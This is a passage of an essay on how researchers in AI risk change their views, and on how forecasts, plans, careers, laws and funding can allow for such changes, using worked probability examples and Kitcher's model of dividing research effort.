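Researchers are probably more likely to publicize a change of view if it surprised them, and this is another selection effect, one that bears more directly on whether they underestimate how much their views will change. Say 100 researchers each change an important view, and 80 had thought the change quite possible while 20 would have dismissed it. If a tenth of the first group and half of the second write about it, readers will see eight unsurprising changes and ten surprising ones. More than half of the published changes will have surprised the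 researchers who made them, compared with a fifth of all the changes.

The numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to expect some bias of this kind. A researcher who had been certain has more to recant, a better story to tell and more readers to correct than one who had said all along that she was only 60 per cent sure. Karnofsky is a partial exception, since he had said that he was open to change and then wrote at length about changing. Wentworth's yearly reviews avoid much of the problem because he decides to write each one before he knows how much his views will have changed.

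Researchers who withdraw a view also explain the change themselves, and people remember their former opinions poorly. Karnofsky's account agrees well with the dated texts that exist. He remembered in 2016 that he had thought AI deserved more serious attention but had felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas, and the posts from 2010 and 2012 support both points. His claim about how he would have predicted the reception of *Superintelligence* is harder to check, because nobody seems to have asked him to write down a prediction before the book came out.

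### What people risk when they recant

A researcher who withdraws a view may lose money, colleagues or the respect of people who agreed with her. Concern about status helped delay Yudkowsky's recantation, and Hinton said he left Google partly so he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Another researcher, whose beliefs changed long before the move into full-time safety work, recalls that academic peers disapproved of taking AGI seriously at all and thinks this probably delayed the move.

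The consequences of publicly changing a view depend on the direction of the change. An academic who becomes worried about AI may look foolish to colleagues, while someone at an alignment organisation who stops worrying may find that her job no longer makes sense to her. If the second consequence is usually worse, people who become less worried will tend to leave quietly, and the public record will contain too many changes towards concern. The record could be skewed the other way among academics. We don't have counts of the silent changes in either group, so we can't use the balance of public withdrawals to estimate which way most people move.

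Publicly withdrawing a view also brings rewards, especially in a community that admires people for changing their minds. Open Philanthropy filed Karnofsky's announcement under "Notable Lessons". Ten days after it appeared, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Update on how we're thinking about openness and information sharing* that he wanted philanthropists to discuss their mistakes publicly so that others could learn faster. His change of view also brought him closer to people he had come to respect. As he grew more positive about effective altruism, the movement in which many AI risk researchers had their friends and funders, he became readier to believe that its arguments were well thought out. That could have been a sensible use of evidence about who reasons well, or social influence, and either would have felt much the same to him.

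Turner probably found it harder to withdraw his view, since he was telling colleagues that some of the ideas behind their work were confused. But by then he had already found a research direction he liked better. It is easier to admit that a project was a mistake when there is another one to move to, which may be partly why researchers often admit the mistake and announce the new project together.

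Social pressure can also lead people to retract a view and later regret the retraction. One reader ranked Turner's essay on reward among the best posts of its year, then retracted the review. The reader later attributed the retraction to insecurity about the technical details and to conforming with people who disagreed with Turner on related questions. Anyone counting changes of mind would have counted this retraction as evidence of learning.

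## How forecasts and plans should allow for future changes of view

Some of the people who withdrew a view, including Karnofsky and Yudkowsky, had admitted beforehand that they might be wrong, but the admission seems to have had little effect on what they did at the time. Expecting to change one's mind is useful only if it alters a forecast or a plan, and it gives a researcher more reason to alter her plans than her forecasts.

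### Correcting for a record of overconfidence

A researcher who expects to change her mind shouldn't adjust her credence for that reason alone. If her credence is consistent, it already averages over the possible changes, so lowering it to allow for them would count the same doubt twice.

A record of overconfidence is a good reason for a researcher to move her forecasts closer to 50 per cent. Suppose she looks up her old forecasts and finds that only 75 per cent of the claims she called 90 per cent likely came true. She can correct for this by taking the square root of her odds. A 90 per cent chance means odds of 9 to 1, and the square root is 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. This halves the logarithm of the odds. It turns 99 per cent into about 91 per cent and leaves 50 per cent unchanged.

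The same correction raises low estimates. A sceptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2 per cent is giving odds of 1 to 49. If he finds that he has been overconfident to this degree, he should take the square root of those odds, which gives 1 to 7, or 12.5 per cent, about six times his original estimate. Thorstad's estimate of one in five million would become about one in 2,200.

Thorstad's case also shows that the rule can go far beyond the evidence for it, since hardly anyone has made enough forecasts at odds of millions to one to know how often they fail. Even at 90 per cent, it takes many forecasts to tell whether someone is overconfident. A forecaster looks overconfident if only 15 of her 20 such claims come true, but a calibrated forecaster would get 15 or fewer right about one time in 23. Most of the questions that are settled within a year or two also concern things like benchmark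 scores, and someone can be good at forecasting those but bad at judging the chance of a catastrophe.

Halving the log-odds does little for a forecaster who keeps missing in the same direction. Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), writes in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that he began each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and each year it didn't. He now treats continued fast progress as the default, although he notes that people who extend recent trends in this way can drive bubbles. A few years is a short record, and Lifland moved his dates earlier five times in a row but then later twice, so it seems wise to correct for such runs only in part.

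Day-to-day swings are easier to deal with. If a researcher's estimate is 10 per cent on some days and 30 on others, though she has learned nothing in between, she can write it down every week for two months and use the average.

### What to shrink towards

Halving the log-odds pulls every estimate towards 50 per cent, which is often the wrong target. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each of the next ten decades. The rule raises each estimate to 25 per cent, for an impossible total of 250 per cent. She should instead move each estimate part of the way towards a baseline, which is the estimate she would give if she knew none of the details.

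The choice of baseline can determine whether the correction raises or lowers the risk estimate. If a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and moves halfway towards 50 per cent in log-odds, she arrives at 25 per cent. If she moves halfway towards 1 per cent, she arrives at about 3 per cent. She may learn from her record that she has been overconfident, but not which baseline to use.

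Choices of this kind account for most of the result calculated in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026). ("P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Liam Robins, a blogger, gave probabilities to 11 claims that contradict the case for catastrophe, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that intelligence brings moral goodness. Combining them produced a 42.22 per cent chance of catastrophe, which he calls his inside view because it comes from his own reasoning about the subject.

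Robins then allowed for people who disagree with him. The median superforecaster in a 2026 survey gave a 0.88 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Robins gave this figure a weight of 60 per cent and his own figure a weight of 40 per cent, which produced a weighted average of 17.42 per cent.

A year earlier, by his later account, his inside view was about 37.5 per cent, but his final estimate was only 3.38 per cent. He had lowered it using three "Bayes factors", numbers that multiply the odds to account for new evidence. One was for the long history of failed predictions that the world would end, another for superforecasters' low estimates, and the third for the apparent calm of AI developers and government officials, who ought to know most.

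He now thinks this method was completely wrong. Most of the failed prophets had little connection to the sciences they warned about, and nobody would be alive to look back on a correct prediction of extinction. The developers may have been quiet because they thought the risk was worth taking, and many have since spoken up. He now includes only the superforecasters in his calculation, and gives them less weight than before, partly because they gave AI just a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. The old method may also have counted some evidence twice, because the superforecasters presumably already knew about the failed prophecies.

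Robins's final figure grew fivefold in a year, while his inside view rose by less than five percentage points. The adjustment from his inside view to his final figure was therefore the least stable part of his forecast. It is still sensitive to choices he calls largely arbitrary. His final figure would have been about 9 per cent if he had given superforecasters the same 80 per cent weight as the year before, and about 5 per cent if he had used his current 60 per cent weight but averaged log-odds instead of percentages.

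Averaging percentages makes sense for someone who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that her own analysis is right and a 60 per cent chance that theirs is. Averaging log-odds gives very low estimates more influence, which makes sense if she thinks the people who gave them had good reason to be so sure. Both methods are defensible, so a forecaster is better off choosing one before she sees the result, to avoid picking whichever gives a comfortable number. She should also publish both figures, as Robins did, so that readers can apply a different weight.

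### Wider forecasts of dates

The usual way to allow for future changes of view when forecasting a date is to widen the forecast. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the case for this in *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argues that everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of years because well-informed people still disagree about when AI will transform the world. His own median is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from three to 100 years away. He gave the same median in a later interview with Wiblin.

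Many forecasters already have wide distributions, although people tend to remember a single year. Kokotajlo's forecast, which Ord discusses, peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27 per cent chance of AI matching top experts by then. Its median is 2030, and its 80 per cent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord suggests that a policymaker who understood this would conclude that AI could reach this level next year or six presidential terms from now.

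A wide forecast doesn't justify picking the date one likes best. Ord compares someone who does this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Widening a forecast evenly makes both early and late dates more likely, unlike the AI Futures Project's allowance for unknown errors.

### Committing now or staying flexible

Plans need a different calculation because changing a plan, unlike changing a forecast, can take time and money. Suppose a researcher must choose between two agendas, only one of which will work. She can commit now to the one she favours, or keep both open for a while, which uses resources worth c. The chance that her present view is right is p, the value of pursuing the right agenda is V, and the chance that she will learn which is right in time to act on it is q.

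If she commits, she can expect pV, because she gets nothing if she is wrong. If she stays flexible, she gets V when she learns the truth in time and otherwise falls back on her present view, so she can expect qV + (1 − q)pV − c. Staying flexible is therefore better when qV(1 − p) is greater than c. It helps only when she is wrong now *and* finds out in time, and those cases have to be common enough to make up for c.

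With p = 0.6, V = 10 and c = 2, committing is worth 6. Flexibility is worth more than that if q is above 0.5. It is worth 6.8 at q = 0.7 and 5.2 at q = 0.3.

Overconfidence makes flexibility seem less valuable than it is. If the researcher were 90 per cent sure of her agenda, she would expect to gain at most 1 from keeping both agendas open, so she would refuse to give up 2 for it even if she were certain to learn the truth. But if her record shows that she is right only 75 per cent of the time when she is 90 per cent sure, the most she could expect to gain is 2.5, and flexibility is the better choice when q is above 0.8.

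Underestimating future changes of view has a similar effect through q. If the researcher with p = 0.6 gives herself a 20 per cent chance of learning the truth in time when the real chance is 60 per cent, she thinks flexibility would gain her 0.8 when it would really gain her 2.4. Flexibility also loses her 2, so she commits when she should have waited. Her credence in the agenda may have been sensible, and she was wrong only about how much she would learn.

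### Short timelines and irreversible steps

Less time before AGI usually means less time to learn. If a researcher has a 20 per cent chance each year of finding out which agenda is right, her chance of finding out in time (q) is 89 per cent over ten years, 59 per cent over four and 49 per cent over three. With the same payoff and cost as before, she should stay flexible if she has four years and commit if she has three.

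She won't know how long she has. If she thinks three years and ten years are equally likely, her average q is 69 per cent, and flexibility is better by a wide margin. Someone who planned around three years because it was the most talked-about date would reach the opposite conclusion.

Researchers are unlikely to learn some things in time, however long they wait. Ord thinks uncertainty about the date of transformative AI will probably last until it is nearly here, when only the bluntest responses will still be possible. A researcher who waits to learn the date before choosing an agenda therefore has a low q, even if AGI is decades away. She may have a high q if she is waiting to see whether a monitoring method catches deceptive models, because somebody can run that experiment this year. It makes sense to give something up for flexibility on questions that people are already working to answer.

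The formula so far treats a commitment as final, but often the researcher can start on her favoured agenda and switch later, at a loss of s. Keeping both agendas open then saves her only that loss, so it is better when q(1 − p)s is greater than c. If s is 3 and c is 2, the saving is at most 1.2 on average, which is less than c, so she should start on her favoured agenda at once and switch if she has to.

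The case for flexibility is stronger when a step could do lasting harm. Suppose pursuing the wrong agenda does damage worth 10, for example by publishing a technique that makes AI more dangerous. The gain from flexibility becomes q(1 − p)(V + 10), and flexibility is now worthwhile with a q of only 0.25. MIRI's decision to keep most of its results private fits this reasoning.

Waiting can also do harm that nobody can undo. In an interview with Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy, Open Philanthropy co-founder Cari Tuna said she regretted how slowly the organisation had acted on lead poisoning. It identified the problem in 2019 but decided, among other things, to wait for more data, while lead continued to harm children's brains irreversibly. Losses of this kind belong in c in the formula, but people who assume that caution does no harm will leave them out.

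### Careers

Most career choices are partly reversible. A doctorate takes years, but much of what a student learns may be useful elsewhere. A student who runs experiments on language models could move between interpretability, evaluations and monitoring fairly easily, while one who masters the mathematics of a single theory may have to start again. A researcher who expects her views to change can therefore still commit to a project, but choose one that would teach her widely useful skills. Wentworth similarly chose a problem that he thought mattered regardless of which target researchers aimed an AI at.

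The risk that AGI will arrive before a long project has an effect can be smaller than it feels. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. It came out in time and drew many people into the field. He then believed for some years that there was no time for another book, but he now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he sees about a one in five chance of transformative AI in that period, so the risk of being too late removes only about a fifth of the book's expected value.

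Ord applies a second discount because he expects more people to work on AI safety later, which makes work done now more valuable than the same work in five years. Taking both discounts into account, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time.

How much weight to give short timelines also depends on a person's position. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It concludes that people who can already do useful work on preventing an AI takeover probably have the most influence if AGI comes early, because few others will be working on the problem. Donors probably have more influence if it comes somewhat later, because organisations need time to grow before they can use large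 sums well. The note also counts more time for people to improve their understanding as an advantage of longer timelines. In other words, q would be higher.

Two people with the same forecast can sensibly make different plans. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests that people at leading AI companies and in important government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. A student can't do much about AI that arrives in 2028, however likely she thinks that is.

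### Laws

A law is usually harder to change than a career, and it binds people who never agreed with the forecast it was based on. Ord cites American export controls on chips. If transformative AI arrives soon, the controls may help the United States keep its lead. If it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and the controls may have helped China get ahead. Ord writes that the White House considered this danger while drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

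Legislators can make a law easier to change by giving it an expiry date or requiring a review after three years. But then companies can't be sure which rules they will face, and opponents get another chance to block the law. A review is worth these drawbacks only if legislators will know more by then. Requiring companies to report the results of their safety tests makes that more likely. If a law has an expiry date but no reporting requirement, legislators may repeat the same argument with no better evidence.

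The possibility of catastrophe complicates the comparison, since the consequences of having no law may also be irreversible. A legislature can relax an unnecessarily strict rule after some years of lost progress, but nobody can correct the mistake if the lack of a rule leads to human extinction. This favours adopting strict rules over waiting for proof of danger, provided legislators can loosen them in practice. But regulators and companies that benefit from a rule will have reasons to defend it, and even a temporary delay to medical advances causes deaths.

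Governments can also prepare to halt AI development without yet deciding to do so. The "off switch" that MIRI proposes would take work now but leave the larger decision open. It suits officials who expect their views to change quickly, since preparing such a system could take longer than changing their minds.

### The case for conviction

A good argument for committing fully is that divided effort often achieves less. In the main example, committing was worth 6. If working on two agendas at once reduced the payoff of the right one from 10 to 7, flexibility would have a net value of only 5, even for a researcher certain to learn the truth in time. Difficult research may well be like this, because someone who spends two days a week on a hard theory may never get far enough to find out whether it works.

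A field can also gain from members who hold on to a view longer than the evidence justifies. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, gives the example of the theory that continents move. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that the necessary forces were impossibly large, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea. Kitcher thinks that they may have been unreasonable, but that the field was better off than if everyone had given up on a theory that turned out to be right.

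He explains why with a model in which scientists choose between two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. If n people use a method, its chance of success is P(1 − e^(−kn)), where P is the highest chance it could reach and k measures how quickly the chance approaches P as more people use the method. For simplicity, he assumes the two methods can't both succeed. With N people in the field, the best number to put on the better method is N/2 + ln(P₁/P₂)/(2k), up to a maximum of N.

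Suppose a field has 100 people, the better method has a ceiling of 60 per cent and the worse one a ceiling of 20 per cent, and k = 0.05. If everyone uses the better method, the field has just under a 60 per cent chance of success. If 61 people use it and 39 use the other, the chance is 74 per cent. The split does better because those 39 people would have added little to the better method, and nobody would have been working on the worse one.

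In a field of 20 people with the same two methods, everyone should use the better one. Dividing the field becomes worthwhile at about 22 people. Alignment research has grown from a handful of people to a field that receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so a degree of concentration that made sense in 2005 may be a mistake now. Kitcher also considers methods that need a minimum number of people before they produce results. If either method would need the whole field to reach its full potential, he finds that everyone should again work on the better one.

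In the field of 100, everybody agrees about which method is better, so 39 people have to work on one they believe is worse. Kitcher calls this the difference between believing a theory and pursuing it. Few people may volunteer, but he shows that ambition can partly solve the problem, because a scientist who wants a prize is more likely to win it where there are fewer competitors. With the numbers above, prize-seekers would settle at 85 on the better method and 15 on the worse, which gives a 70 per cent chance of success. Stubborn people solve the problem too, since they will pursue the unpopular method without any reward.

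The history of stomach ulcers suggests that a field can abandon a correct idea for decades if its plans don't allow for changes of view. In 1954, a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea about thirty years later and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

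Stubbornness helps a field only while the question is open. In computer simulations of groups that choose between two methods, members who start with firm opinions keep both methods in use for longer, which helps the group find the better one. If they also hear little about each other's results, they may still disagree after 10,000 rounds of experiments. A field therefore needs its stubborn members to publish their failures and eventually give in.

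Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise the right answer once somebody finds it, as chemists can with a molecule's structure. Alignment research doesn't fit this assumption, because there is no agreed test yet of whether a method would keep a superintelligent system safe. A stubborn group could go on for decades without anyone being able to show that it was wrong, so it would need a stopping condition of the kind that Nanda's team recommends.

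The field benefits when some people keep working on an unpopular idea, but they don't need to be overconfident in it to do so. A researcher can say that her agenda has a 20 per cent chance of success and still give it all her time, and donors can then compare it fairly with the alternatives. Some people may find it hard to work for years on something they expect to fail. A little overconfidence could help them, but it would still mislead anyone who relied on their estimates.

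### Funders who diversify while researchers specialise

A foundation can make hundreds of grants, so it can support several agendas and shift money between them as evidence comes in. This lets a researcher, who has only one career, commit to one agenda and give it full attention. This division of labour addresses much of the argument for conviction, because the field can hedge without anyone having to work on two agendas at once.

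Berger's letter says that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and that it funds a range of approaches and favours work that seems useful in many possible futures. Some of its best results came from small grants made when it knew little. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows, and the programme now takes around 100 people at a time. MATS reports that more than 80 per cent of its former participants work full-time in the field. A small first grant is a cheap way to learn, because the funder can stop if the project fails and expand it if it works.

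The foundation's more recent decisions lean further towards short timelines but still allow for longer ones. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving says it expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety, security and training in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025. One team now plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while teams organised by subject hedge across different dates. The head of this work writes that her timelines have shortened, but that most of the grants would be worth making even if AI took much longer.

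The foundation also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. This is its biggest AI safety grant so far, but it is less than a sixth of the year's expected total, so the foundation can let one organisation commit fully without committing itself to the same degree.

Coefficient Giving has also made its decisions faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and one grant of $10 million took 12 days from the first conversation. A funder that decides quickly can also change course quickly when its views change. But this can create risk for researchers, who can't plan a three-year project around a donor who may lose interest in six months. Longer grants move some of this risk back to the funder. Redwood Research's latest funding covers two years and Epoch AI's covers three.

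Many grants can amount to a single bet if they all depend on the same assumption. If five agendas each have an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 per cent. If all five depend on an assumption that has a 30 per cent chance of being true, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 30 per cent. This could apply to five interpretability projects that assume models store concepts in one particular way, or to five projects in different subjects that all assume AGI will resemble today's language models. A funder who wants to allow for changes of view should ask which single discovery would make the most grants useless at once.

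Funders also share sources, friends and sometimes staff, so they may make the same mistakes. A foundation run entirely by sceptics about AI risk, or entirely by people worried about it, would have trouble noticing what the other group had got right. Separate funders with different views would help, but funders' resources are very unequal. EA Funds is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a fund for work on transformative AI, which is starting with about $1 million, roughly a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. EA Funds plans to publish quarterly reports on what the new fund supports and why. Donors could learn more from those reports if each one included an estimate of the chance that the fund will drop its main priorities within two years.
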